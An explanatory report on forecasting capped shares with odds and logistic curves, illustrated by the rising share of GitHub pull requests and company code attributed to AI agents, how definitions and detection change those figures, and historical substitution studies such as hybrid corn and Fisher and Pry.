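# Forecasting quantities capped at 100%: the share of code and tasks done by AI

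## Shares, odds and S-curves

A share is a part divided by the whole, such as the fraction of households that own a telephone or the fraction of a company's code that an AI system wrote. Forecasters often extrapolate recent growth, which for a young technology tends to be fast and roughly steady in percentage terms. This works tolerably for a count, which has no upper limit. But a share can't exceed 100%, so a forecast that keeps multiplying it by the same growth factor eventually gives an impossible answer, and it is usually wrong well before then.

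On GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, people propose changes to a project through pull requests, which others can review before the changes go in. AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks from written instructions, opened 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and just over 40% in September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes both figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on its platform. The share grew by a factor of about 2.35 in six months. Growth by the same factor would bring it to 94% after another six months and 221% six months after that.

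The 221% is impossible, since a share can't exceed 100%. The 94% is suspicious because it would require the share that agents did not start to fall from 60% to 6% in the same length of time it took to fall from 83% to 60%, between March and September.

A count can grow faster than the corresponding share when the total is also growing. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, but their share grew only by a factor of 2.35 because the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 (own calculation). Pull requests with no detected agent also rose, by more than half. So a rising share does not necessarily mean that the old way of working is shrinking, only that the new way is growing faster.

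### Odds and log-odds

The odds of a share p are p/(1 − p), the share divided by the remainder. A share of 25% has odds of 1/3, and tripling the odds repeatedly raises the share to 50%, 75%, 90%, 96.4% and then 98.8%. The share never reaches 100%, however many times the odds are multiplied, whereas the doubling forecast for GitHub had no such limit.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so if a share's odds triple every year, its log-odds rise by about 1.10 a year. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so forecasters can extend a straight line through them as far into the future as they like and convert every point on it back into a share between 0% and 100%.

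| Share | What is left | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 75% | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 4.60 |

Between March and September, the doubling time of the GitHub share was a little under five months, while that of its odds was about three and a half months (own calculations). A doubling time therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to the share or the odds.

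### Curves that level off

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling, the level at which the share stops rising. Its inflection point is the level at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. The best-known S-curve is the logistic, whose log-odds follow a straight line when the ceiling is 100%. Its inflection point is at half the ceiling, so 50% for a ceiling of 100% and 35% for a ceiling of 70%. Other S-curves can start to slow at a lower or higher fraction of the ceiling.

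Forecasters took the approach largely from Griliches (1957), *Hybrid Corn*, which studied how American farmers switched from ordinary to hybrid corn, beginning in the 1930s. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing different strains, and it yielded some 15 to 20% more. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of the new seed in each state and in smaller farming districts. Each curve described an area's switch by its origin (when it began), slope (how fast it went) and ceiling (the share at which it levelled off).

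A later account for general scientists, Griliches (1960), *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, illustrates the three numbers. Griliches dated the origin by the year in which an area planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrid seed, which was 1936 in parts of Iowa and after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. A slope of 1.00 meant that an area took four years to go from 12% to 88%, and a slope of 0.5 meant eight. The log-odds are about −2 at 12% and +2 at 88%, so a line that climbs one unit a year takes four years to get from one to the other. A slope of 1.00 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 every year. Where the ceiling is below 100%, the percentages have to be percentages of the ceiling.

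The ceilings varied widely. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt planted close to 100% hybrid seed, while the South was heading for something like 70 to 80%. Western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had already levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because hybrid seed was not profitable there except on the better land or under irrigation. A forecast that assumed a 100% ceiling for western Kansas would have been badly wrong, and the early years of the Kansas curve would not have given much warning. Griliches added that better hybrids or a better market for corn could raise a ceiling, although a fixed ceiling fitted the data well in all but the most marginal areas.

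Griliches explained most of the differences between areas by profit. Seed companies entered the richest markets first, and farmers switched fastest where the gain per acre and per farm was largest. The curve itself includes none of these factors. Looking back on the work, he described time in it as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises as time passes and the equation doesn't explain why. This matters for forecasting because a slope estimated under one set of prices and products may not hold under the next.

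Others soon extended the idea beyond farming. In 1961, Edwin Mansfield modelled how a new technique spreads between firms and tested the model on twelve innovations in four industries. Decades later, Metcalfe reviewed that work and treated the logistic curve as only one case of a more general law of selection among rival innovations. Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) studied first purchases of eleven household goods, assuming that when a person first buys depends on how many others have already bought. Bass used the model for a long-range forecast of color television sales. Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971) studied how new products replace old ones and reported that a simple formula fitted a wide variety of cases remarkably well. This is the closest of these cases to AI-written code, because any share the new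 method gains is lost by the old one.

### Testing a forecast

A good fit to a finished history is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has the whole curve can choose the ceiling and slope that match it, while a forecaster partway up the curve has to guess them.

A backtest fits a forecasting method to early data only and compares the resulting forecast with the later data. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) describe a typical example in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*. Yoon and Lee fitted the Bass model to yearly patent counts from 1965 to 1994 and then checked it against the counts for 1995 to 1999. The forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecast may use, is 1994 here. A forecast from a single origin may be accurate by chance, so a stronger design moves the origin along the series and repeats the test. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies,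 using a moving window of six years.

Such tests are rare. Tsai and colleagues started with 5,498 search results and kept 25 studies, requiring, among other things, that each study hold back some data and report an error measure. They deliberately excluded research on adoption because they wanted forecasts of how well technologies perform, so their review is useful as a guide to method but provides little evidence of how well anyone forecasts shares.

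A backtest needs a measure of forecast error, and for shares the choice of measure affects how accurate the forecast appears. One option is the difference between forecast and outcome in percentage points. Another is a factor, the larger number divided by the smaller.

At low shares, the ratio of outcome to forecast is a better guide to accuracy than the error in percentage points. A forecast of 2% against an outcome of 4% is off by only 2 points, but the ratio of 2 shows that it missed half of what happened. A forecast of 60% against an outcome of 62% is also off by 2 points, but the ratio is 1.03 and the miss hardly matters.

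Near 100%, the factor between the forecast and actual shares is no longer a useful measure of error. If the forecast is 95% and the outcome is 99%, the error is 4 points, or a factor of 1.04, and both make it look trivial. But the forecast left 5% of the work to people and the outcome left them 1%, a fivefold difference. That difference matters more to a manager deciding how many programmers to keep writing code by hand. The odds show this difference, since they are 19 for a share of 95% and 99 for a share of 99%, a factor of 5.2.

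At low shares the odds are almost equal to the share, so a factor on the odds is nearly the same as a factor on the share. For 2% against 4%, the odds factor is 2.04 and the share factor is 2. This makes the odds factor a reasonable single measure for the whole range. It also gives the same error whether one forecasts the part AI does or the part people do, which the share factor does not guarantee.

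However, log-odds scoring doesn't work for a share of exactly 0% or 100%, or for a doubling forecast that has run past 100%. Odds also magnify errors in the data. If a detector misses a few cases and measures a true share of 99% as 97%, the odds drop from 99 to about 32, and a forecaster who was exactly right appears to be off by a factor of three. Above about 95%, an error in odds may be mostly measurement error, so it makes sense to report the error in percentage points too.

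### Could do, used for, does alone

Even a well-tested forecast can mislead if it concerns the wrong share. Discussions of AI and work mix up at least three of them.

- *What AI could do* is the share of tasks that a system would complete to some stated standard if somebody handed them over. Researchers estimate it with tests or by judging lists of tasks.
- *What AI is used for* is the share of real work in which people bring it in.
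- *What AI does alone* is the share that it carries through to the end with no person correcting or approving the result.

GitHub's 40% belongs to the middle category. It counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent that GitHub could detect, and as Rojas explains, those drafts are then reviewed and merged like any other change. The human work does not necessarily shrink in proportion. About 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, against 79% of the rest, which can leave a reviewer with more to check.

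Southern farmers were late to adopt hybrid corn at first because good hybrids for the South did not exist until the mid-1940s. Once good seed was on sale, use still took years to catch up. In Iowa, almost no farmer planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it was higher than the share of acreage planted with it. Similarly, a survey finding that most programmers use AI does not show that AI writes most of the code.

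The three shares have no fixed order. The used-for share can exceed the could-do share, because people use AI on tasks it cannot finish and then repair the result. A company that requires a person to approve every change can have AI drafting 100% of its code while the share AI does alone stays at 0%. A company rule then sets the ceiling on that last share, and forecasters cannot find that ceiling by fitting a curve to the drafting figures.

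In an invented example, a team receives 100 requests for changes in a month. An agent could handle 70 of them to the team's standard. The team gives it 40, and five of the resulting changes are merged without anyone reading them. The could-do share is therefore 70%, the used-for share 40% and the share done alone 5%, with odds of about 2.3, 0.67 and 0.05. If all three odds doubled at the same pace with a ceiling of 100%, the could-do share would pass 90% after two doublings and the used-for share after four. The share done alone would need more than seven, and 100% is a generous ceiling for it.

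## What a share of AI-written code counts

Published figures for AI-written code describe what people use AI for, and they vary widely. In April 2026, Google put AI's share of its new code at 75%. A survey of developers at more than 500 organisations found a share of 27.4% for the first quarter of that year. Some of the gap is presumably real, since Google develops AI models and most companies don't, but the two figures also measure different things.

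The 27.4% comes from Reock (2026), *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, written for DX, a company that tracks how software teams work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside surveys from two other software companies, Sonar and New Relic. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, instead trained a program to recognise AI-written code in public projects on GitHub. In the table, "merged" code has been accepted into a project.

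| Series | Counted as AI | Out of | Method of detection | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Pull requests whose first draft came from an agent | All pull requests on the platform | GitHub detects the agent | 17% (March 2026), over 40% (September 2026) |
| Google | New code that AI generated | All new code at Google | Company's internal figures | Over 25% (October 2024), well over 30% (April 2025), nearly 50% (October 2025), 75% (April 2026) |
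| DX | Merged code that AI wrote | Each developer's merged code | Developers estimate it | 22% (late 2025), 27.4% (early 2026) |
| Sonar | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Code each respondent committed or contributed | Respondents estimate it | 42% (2025) |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions that AI wrote | Functions that U.S. developers wrote or substantially changed in public projects | A trained classifier | 0% (2020), 30.1% (December 2024) |

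### Pull requests, lines and people

GitHub's series counts pull requests, so a one-line fix counts as much as a change to fifty files. It also includes drafts, so the share of merged changes may differ. For example, if agents opened 40% of pull requests, and reviewers merged half of those and 80% of everyone else's, agents would account for 29% of merged changes (own calculation, using invented merge rates).

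GitHub's activity totals at least have wide coverage. They generally include both public and private repositories (a repository is a project's stored code), according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). Every other series in the table covers only one company, a panel of respondents or public code.

The unit matters because projects that use agents tend to be much busier. Rojas reports that, among repositories created during the year *Octoverse* covers, those with an agent configuration file, which sets up or directs a coding agent, averaged eight times as many commits (saved changes) as those without. GitHub calls this a correlation, and busy projects may be more likely to set up an agent. Either way, a share counted in commits would probably be much higher than one counted in repositories.

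Surveys such as DX's give each developer equal weight, regardless of how much code they merged. DX asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote and averages the answers. If one developer merged 1,000 lines, 80% of them written by AI, and another merged 200 lines, 10% of them written by AI, their answers would average 45%, but AI would have written 820 of the 1,200 lines, or 68%. If the heaviest users of AI also merge the most code, DX's average understates AI's share of merged code.

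Reock describes the DX result as holding steady at around 30%, but the share rose from 22% to 27.4% in one quarter. The odds rose by a third, and at that pace they would double about every seven months (own calculation). Among daily AI users, the share rose from 24.1% to 30.8%, while weekly and monthly users reported smaller increases. Reock had expected a bigger jump after the strong models of late 2025 and suspected that most teams had not yet adapted to them, but two readings are too few to tell whether that is the reason.

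### Finding what AI wrote

Rojas notes that GitHub describes its count as a minimum, since it includes only the agents that GitHub detects. GitHub can presumably spot an agent easily if it runs on a cloud service and opens the pull request itself, but an agent that runs on a programmer's laptop may leave a pull request that looks like the programmer's own.

A steady undercount has a limited effect on a forecast, but a changing one can distort the growth rate. If GitHub detected 60% of agent-started pull requests in March and 80% in September, the true shares would be 28% and 50%, and the odds would have doubled every four and a half months, not every three and a half as the detected shares imply (own calculation). Those detection rates are hypothetical, but a shift like this is plausible. According to EconoTimes, GitHub said activity picked up around June as models improved, agent tools spread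 and more agents ran in the cloud, without singling out one cause.

Some agents sign their work, for example by adding a line to a commit that names them as co-author. Robbes and colleagues used these traces to track agents across repositories. In critical open-source projects, the share of pull requests with an AI co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, well below the 17% that GitHub measured across its whole platform in March 2026. Maintainers of critical projects may be more cautious, or counting signatures may miss more agents than GitHub's own detection does, since a programmer can delete the line. The two figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

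Daniotti and colleagues identified AI-written code with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, rather than by signatures. They trained it on functions, blocks of code that each do one job, in the programming language Python. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed, with some from 2022 and 2024 because programming styles change. To get AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. They then ran the classifier on 31 million functions from 80 million contributions to GitHub projects.

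Given one AI function and one human function at random, the classifier gives the AI one the higher score about 96% of the time. But a score needs a cut-off, and any cut-off produces two kinds of error. The true positive rate is the fraction of AI functions that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of human functions that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is a mixture of the two:

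detected share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (detected share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 85% of AI-written functions and 5% of human-written ones (invented rates), and AI wrote 300 of 1,000 functions. The classifier flags 255 of the 300 AI-written functions and 35 of the 700 human-written ones, which makes 290, or 29%. The correction gives (0.29 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.30, the true share.

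Here the two errors nearly cancel. At a true share of 2%, the same classifier would flag 6.6%, more than three times the true share, because almost all the code is human-written and some of it gets flagged. At a true share of 90%, it would flag only 77%. Between those two points, the log-odds of the true share rise by 6.1 and those of the detected share by only 3.9, so the uncorrected series climbs too slowly. The detected share could never pass 85%, even if AI wrote everything, and a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to it might mistake that limit for a ceiling on adoption.

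The U.S. series starts at 0% in 2020, which suggests it was corrected, since an imperfect classifier would have flagged some human-written code. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's false positive and true positive rates. If the false positive rate in the example were 10%, the true share would be about 25%, not 30%. Researchers can estimate this rate from old code, since anything the classifier flags from before AI tools existed is a mistake. The true positive rate is harder to estimate because the test examples came straight from a model, whereas programmers edit AI-written code and switch to newer models that may write differently. If the classifier catches a smaller share of real AI code than of test code, the corrected share is too low.

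The estimates also vary by population. For December 2024, when the U.S. share was 30.1%, Daniotti and colleagues estimated about 24% for Germany, 23% for France and 22% for India, but about 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The U.S. figure covers all U.S.-based users they could identify, while the others come from samples of 2,000 programmers per country. The Chinese figure may be off because many programmers there use Gitee, a rival to GitHub. Among U.S. users, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced for 28%, so a panel's mix of newcomers and veterans can shift its average by several percentage points.

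Surveys rely on respondents to judge how much of their code is AI-generated. DX plans to compare developers' answers with an automatic measure of AI-generated code, which should show how far people misjudge their own share.

### What counts as AI's work

GitHub's series leaves out autocomplete, which suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types. A pull request with half its lines written by autocomplete still counts as having no agent involved. If programmers switched from autocomplete to agents, GitHub's share would therefore rise even if AI wrote the same number of lines as before.

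Sonar asked a much broader question. It surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers, and 979 of them estimated how much of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted". The average was 42%, against DX's 22% for the last quarter of that year. The wording probably explains more of this gap than the sample does. A function that a person wrote and AI then cleaned up might count as significantly assisted, but few people would say that AI wrote it. Sonar's sample could also have raised the average, since everyone in it had used AI at work in the preceding year, but even DX's daily users put their share at only 24.1% in the same quarter.

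New Relic's survey, which Hanover Research conducted, asked managers instead. Of 200 U.S. technology decision-makers, 67% said that AI generated or significantly refactored (restructured without changing what it does) between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. The respondents came from larger companies that already used AI in software engineering, and they were estimating AI's share of other people's work. EconoTimes warns that averaging the Google, Sonar and New Relic figures would not give an industry-wide share, because their populations and definitions differ.

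AI's share also depends on when the code is counted. A suggestion counts as accepted as soon as the programmer takes it, even if the programmer deletes half of it a minute later. Suppose that in a week programmers accept 500 lines of AI suggestions and type another 500 themselves. Before merging, they delete 200 of the AI lines and 50 of their own. AI's share is 50% of the code entered but 40% of the code merged, and it could fall further if the AI lines need more rewriting than the programmers' lines in the following months.

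Boilerplate, the long and routine parts of a program, tends to push the share up. If a programmer writes 100 lines of difficult logic and has an agent write 900 lines of tests for it, the AI share is 90%, although the 100 lines may have taken most of the day. Companies can add to this effect by setting targets, because the easiest way for an engineer to help meet one is to let AI write more of the routine code. Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

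### How Google's definition moved

Google's series is most often quoted as a trend, but its definition has changed. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* defined the share for code completion, Google's autocomplete feature, as the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. The denominator excluded pasted text. On this measure, AI was supplying half of the characters in mid-2024.

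That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a much lower number. Futurism quotes him as saying that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google", which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI use at Google is unlikely to have halved in a few months, so a wider denominator is the more likely explanation. If pasted text and the output of other automatic tools made up half of all new code, and AI supplied half of the rest, its share of the total would be a quarter.

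The wording changed again in April 2025. In Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai recalled the earlier figure as 25% of checked-in code, meaning code added to the company's shared store, that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions". He said the figure was now well over 30%. Taken literally, this wording could count an entire change as AI code if it contains one accepted suggestion. If 30 of every 100 equally long changes contained suggestions, and the suggestions made up 40% of the lines in those changes, AI would have written 12% of the lines. Pichai was answering an analyst's question and may not have intended a new definition. Google used different wording on a page about how its staff use AI, where it wrote that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code.

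On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) in October, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said AI generated nearly half of all code, but she did not define the figure. When Pichai gave the 75% figure in April 2026, he said the share had been 50% of new code the previous autumn.

Press reports made the denominator even less clear. The headline of McKenna (2024), *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, appears to cover all of Google's code, though the article says new code. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported Pichai's April 2025 remark as the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code, a different quantity.

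Daniotti and colleagues call their U.S. estimate of about 30% "remarkably similar" to what Microsoft and Google claimed. But TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in "some projects", which could mean few or many. Because the three numbers count different things in different populations, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

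Changes in definition matter most for the growth rate. If 25%, 50% and 75% all measured the same thing, Google's odds tripled in the year to October 2025 and then tripled again in about six months. Some of that acceleration is probably real. Semafor quotes Pichai calling the company's workflow "truly agentic" by April 2026, with engineers supervising autonomous digital teams instead of prompting an AI to complete code. But the move to agents may also have widened what counts as AI-generated, from suggestions that engineers accepted one at a time to whole changes that an agent wrote. Google's published figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from each.

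### One month, three readings

An invented team of ten developers shows how much definitions alone can change the measured share of AI-written code. Two of the developers hand nearly everything to agents. In one month, they open 40 pull requests averaging 975 lines, and AI writes 95% of the code in each. The other eight open 60 pull requests averaging 200 lines, and autocomplete writes 10% of the code in each. In this example, detection is perfect, everyone answers surveys accurately and reviewers merge everything.

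| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the developers' answers | (2 × 95% + 8 × 10%) / 10 | 27% |
| Pull requests that agents started | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Lines that AI wrote | 38,250 / 51,000 | 75% |

All three are correct. The first is low because eight of the ten developers barely use AI, and the last is high because the other two produce more than three quarters of the code.

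If two more developers switch to agents and work exactly as the first two do, the readings rise by 17, 24 and 11 percentage points, to 44%, 64% and 86%. In percentage points, the share of lines has grown least, and it has the least room left to grow. The odds grow by factors of 2.1, 2.7 and 2.1, so on that scale the average answer and the share of lines have grown equally fast.

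## Doubling the share versus doubling the odds

A doubling forecast and a logistic forecast can both exactly fit GitHub's readings of 17% for March 2026 and 40% for September 2026, because each has two adjustable numbers. The doubling forecast assumes that the share keeps growing by a constant factor, and the logistic forecast assumes that the odds do. By September 2027, the two forecasts differ by more than 130 percentage points.

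### The two rules, step by step

Let p0 be the share at the start, and let t count periods of six months. The doubling rule is

share after t periods = p0 × g^t

where g is the factor by which the share grows in one period. For GitHub, g is 2.35, and the rule works the same way for any constant factor.

The logistic rule needs one more step, because it works on the odds and then converts them back into a share:

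odds after t periods = p0/(1 − p0) × k^t

share after t periods = odds / (1 + odds)

Here k is the factor by which the odds grow in one period. GitHub's odds were 0.17/0.83 = 0.205 in March and 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 in September, so k is 3.25. Six more months of growth at the same rate gives odds of 0.667 × 3.25 = 2.17, which is a share of 2.17/3.17 = 68.5%.

| Month | Doubling forecast | Odds in the logistic forecast | Logistic forecast |
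|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (measured) | 17% | 0.205 | 17% |
| September 2026 (measured) | 40% | 0.667 | 40% |
| March 2027 | 94% | 2.17 | 68.5% |
| September 2027 | 221% | 7.06 | 87.6% |
| March 2028 | 521% | 22.99 | 95.8% |

The projections are this report's own calculations, not GitHub's. The doubling forecast passes 100% in about April 2027. Capping it there makes it hardly more believable, because the agents' share would gain more each month than the month before until no other pull requests remained, and then stop growing abruptly. The logistic forecast passes its inflection point, 50%, in about November 2026, and growth in the share slows from then on. The odds keep growing at the same rate. They more than triple between September 2027 and March 2028, but that adds only 8 points to the share.

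### Why the odds might grow at a steady pace

*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of how new products spread, explains that models of one technology replacing another keep the logistic form because real adoption, like the logistic curve, tends to speed up and then slow down. That is a fairly weak reason, since many other curves do the same. The growth rates of the two kinds of output provide a better reason.

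Let A be the amount of work that AI does in a month and H the amount that everyone else does. Suppose A grows at a steady rate a and H at a steady rate h:

A = A0 × e^(at)

H = H0 × e^(ht)

AI's share is A/(A + H) and the remainder is H/(A + H). Dividing one by the other cancels the total, so the odds are simply A/H:

odds = (A0/H0) × e^((a − h)t)

log-odds = ln(A0/H0) + (a − h) × t

The log-odds follow a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. This is exact at every share. Only the difference matters, so AI output growing 30% a year while human output stays flat gives the same curve as AI output growing 43% a year while human output grows 10%, because 1.43/1.10 is 1.30.

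*Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) reaches the same result for competing products. It groups a product's rivals together and gives the product a constant advantage over them in how fast sales multiply. The ratio of the product's market share to its rivals' combined share then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A new product whose sales multiply more slowly than the market average disappears, which corresponds to a negative a − h here.

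By GitHub's counts, agent pull requests rose about sixfold, from 18 million in March to 110 million in September. Dividing each count by the agents' share gives totals of about 108 million and 275 million, so other pull requests rose from about 90 million to 165 million, a factor of about 1.84. The odds that a pull request came from an agent therefore rose by a factor of about 3.25, which is 6 divided by 1.84. In monthly terms, agent pull requests grew by about 35%, the others by 11% and the odds by 22% (own calculations).

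The match would occur for any two months because it is only arithmetic, so it is not evidence for the logistic. The assumption that both growth rates stay constant does need evidence, and two readings can't test it. Rojas reports that the agents' share rose in every month measured, but activity picked up around June, so the rates may well have changed even within those six months.

If both GitHub rates held until September 2027, there would be about 560 million pull requests a month without an agent, more than six times as many as in March 2026. They would make up only 12% of the total, because agents would be opening about 4 billion a month (own calculations).

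That is an enormous number, given that GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the whole year to September 2026. But the logistic forecast doesn't require it, since it depends only on the gap between the two growth rates. If agent pull requests tripled every six months while the others shrank by 8%, the odds would still rise about 3.25-fold. The main risk to the forecast is a slowdown that affects one side more than the other. If agents run short of computing power, or of people to review their work, their growth falls while the growth of hand-started work may not, in which case the log-odds would stop rising in a straight line.

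The line also bends when a total combines groups at different stages. If two equally large groups of programmers have AI shares of 10% and 90%, and the odds in each group triple, the shares become 25% and 96.4%. The combined share rises from 50% to 60.7%, so the combined odds rise only 1.5-fold, even though each group follows a logistic curve exactly. GitHub probably has groups as different as these, so its projections above may be too fast even if each group's odds keep growing at the same rate.

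### Fisher and Pry's substitution model

Fisher and Pry's paper, which first appeared as a General Electric research report in 1970, applied the logistic curve to pairs of competing products. It started from the idea that technical advances consist largely of one way of meeting a need replacing another, as Coccia (2019) summarises it in *Killer Technologies*. Fisher and Pry also assumed that once the new product has gained "a few percent", the substitution "will proceed to completion", as Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) put it in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*.

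The model also needs a speed. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, writes it as a differential equation. With f for the new product's share and c for a constant, it is

df/dt = c × f × (1 − f)

Dividing both sides by f gives the share's percentage growth rate, which is c times (1 − f), the share still left to win. A product with 5% of the market grows at nearly the full rate c, one with 50% at half that rate, and one with 90% at a tenth of it. Dividing by (1 − f) as well shows that the log-odds rise at a constant rate c, so c is the same quantity as a − h above. For GitHub, c is 0.197 a month, so the share grows by about 16% a month when it is at 17%, 12% at 40% and 2% at 90% (own calculations).

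Fisher and Pry plotted f/(1 − f) against time with a logarithmic vertical axis, so that a person could check the fit by eye and extend the line with a ruler. They described the speed by the takeover time, the time a product needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The odds are 1/9 at one end and 9 at the other, a factor of 81, so

takeover time = ln(81)/c = 4.39/c

GitHub's takeover time on this measure would be about 22 months, from roughly December 2025 to October 2027. Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions, which Peterka reproduces, includes much slower ones.

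| New product or process | What it replaced | Takeover time (years) | Year the new one reached half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | Natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Water-based house paint | Oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth steel | Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic floors in homes | Hardwood floors | 25 | 1966 |
| Organic insecticides | Inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
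| Plastics in cars | Metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic oxygen furnace steel | Open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |

The others include margarine for butter, plastic for leather, and detergent for soap in both the United States and Japan. To put all 17 on one graph, Fisher and Pry measured time from the year each new product reached half the market and divided it by the takeover time. The points then fall close to a single curve. According to Peterka, the main outliers are for synthetic rubber, which got a large push during the Second World War.

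The 17 cases are weaker confirmation than they look. Plastics in cars have a halfway year of 1981, which was a forecast because the paper came out a decade earlier. At least seven of the 17, including rubber, house paint and floors, had not yet reached 90% in 1971 by the dates in Peterka's table (own calculation), so they are little evidence about whether a substitution runs to completion. The list also has no product that stalled after winning a few percent of its market, and such a product wouldn't have a takeover time to report. The fits do show that the log-odds of a substitution already under way can stay close to a straight line for decades.

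Peterka stressed that the model describes shares and leaves total production aside. Unknown outside factors can push the total up or down, while the shares move much more regularly. Steel production in the Soviet Union appeared to follow the same kind of line, although planners rather than markets made the decisions. The slope of the line shows how fast a substitution happens. Fisher and Pry, quoted by Coccia, warned that this speed reflects how unevenly matched the old and new products are, and does not simply measure the pace of technical advance. A fast takeover of coding by agents could therefore mean that agents are improving quickly, or that the work they replace was slow and expensive.

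The model handles only two competitors. The energy researchers Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that wood, coal, oil and gas could not all follow logistic curves at once. In their version, each fuel rises along a logistic curve, levels off and then declines along another, and the oldest fuel still growing gets whatever share the others leave. In an earlier summary of the project, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) put a fuel's peak share at 60% to 70% of world energy, because the next fuel always arrived before the last had finished taking over.

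Programmers also have more than two options, since they can type code, accept autocomplete suggestions or hand the task to an agent. The log-odds of autocomplete's share could rise in a straight line for years and then fall as agents spread, with no sign of the fall in the early data.

### When the two rules part

Early growth gives about the same factor whether a forecaster measures it on the share or on the odds. Suppose the forecaster then applies that factor from a base of p0. Let E be the resulting doubling forecast, which means that the total growth factor is E/p0. The logistic forecast multiplies the odds by this factor instead:

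odds = p0/(1 − p0) × E/p0 = E/(1 − p0)

logistic forecast = E/(1 + E − p0)

If the share follows a logistic curve, the doubling forecast E is too high by a fraction E − p0, where p0 is the starting share. For example, a fivefold rise from 4% gives a doubling forecast of 20%. That is too high by 0.20 − 0.04, or 16%, so the logistic forecast is 20% / 1.16, or about 17%.

| Growth factor from a base of 4% | Doubling forecast | Logistic forecast | Doubling forecast too high by |
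|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 7.7% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 17.2% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 29.4% | 36% |
| 20 | 80% | 45.5% | 76% |

The overshoot depends only on how many percentage points the forecast has climbed, whatever the starting share. A forecast that has climbed 10 points by doubling the share is 10% higher than one made by doubling the odds, which is acceptable for many purposes. After a climb of 50 points, it is 50% higher. A forecaster can therefore quickly judge whether the choice of rule matters.

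The overshoot rule holds only if the growth factor comes from small shares. Even at 4% it is slightly off, because a logistic curve that matches the share's growth rate there reaches 18.2% instead of 17.2%. The rule is far off for GitHub. It would put the March 2027 doubling forecast 54% above the logistic one, but the actual gap is 37%, because GitHub's odds grew by a factor of 3.25 while its share grew by a factor of only 2.35.

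Kucharavy and De Guio (2009), in *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting*, point out that a logistic far below its limit closely resembles exponential growth. Early data are therefore nearly useless for telling whether a share or its odds are doubling. A share that starts at 0.5% and doubles three times reaches 1%, 2% and 4%. If its odds double instead, it reaches 0.995%, 1.97% and 3.86%. A survey would need roughly 80,000 respondents to tell 4% from 3.86% with reasonable confidence, even if the forecaster knew the starting share and the growth factor exactly. Five more doublings would take the share to 128% under the first rule and 56% under the second (own calculations).

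A good fit at 1% or 2% therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either the doubling rule or the logistic, and it may not support either of them. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) notes that Fisher and Pry's model implies exponential early growth, but finds that early growth in its own data followed a power law, in which the share is proportional to elapsed time raised to some power. If the power is 2, a share that quadruples between month 3 and month 6 takes until month 12 to quadruple again. Each doubling takes longer than the last, long before the 100% limit matters, so both rules would forecast too high a share.

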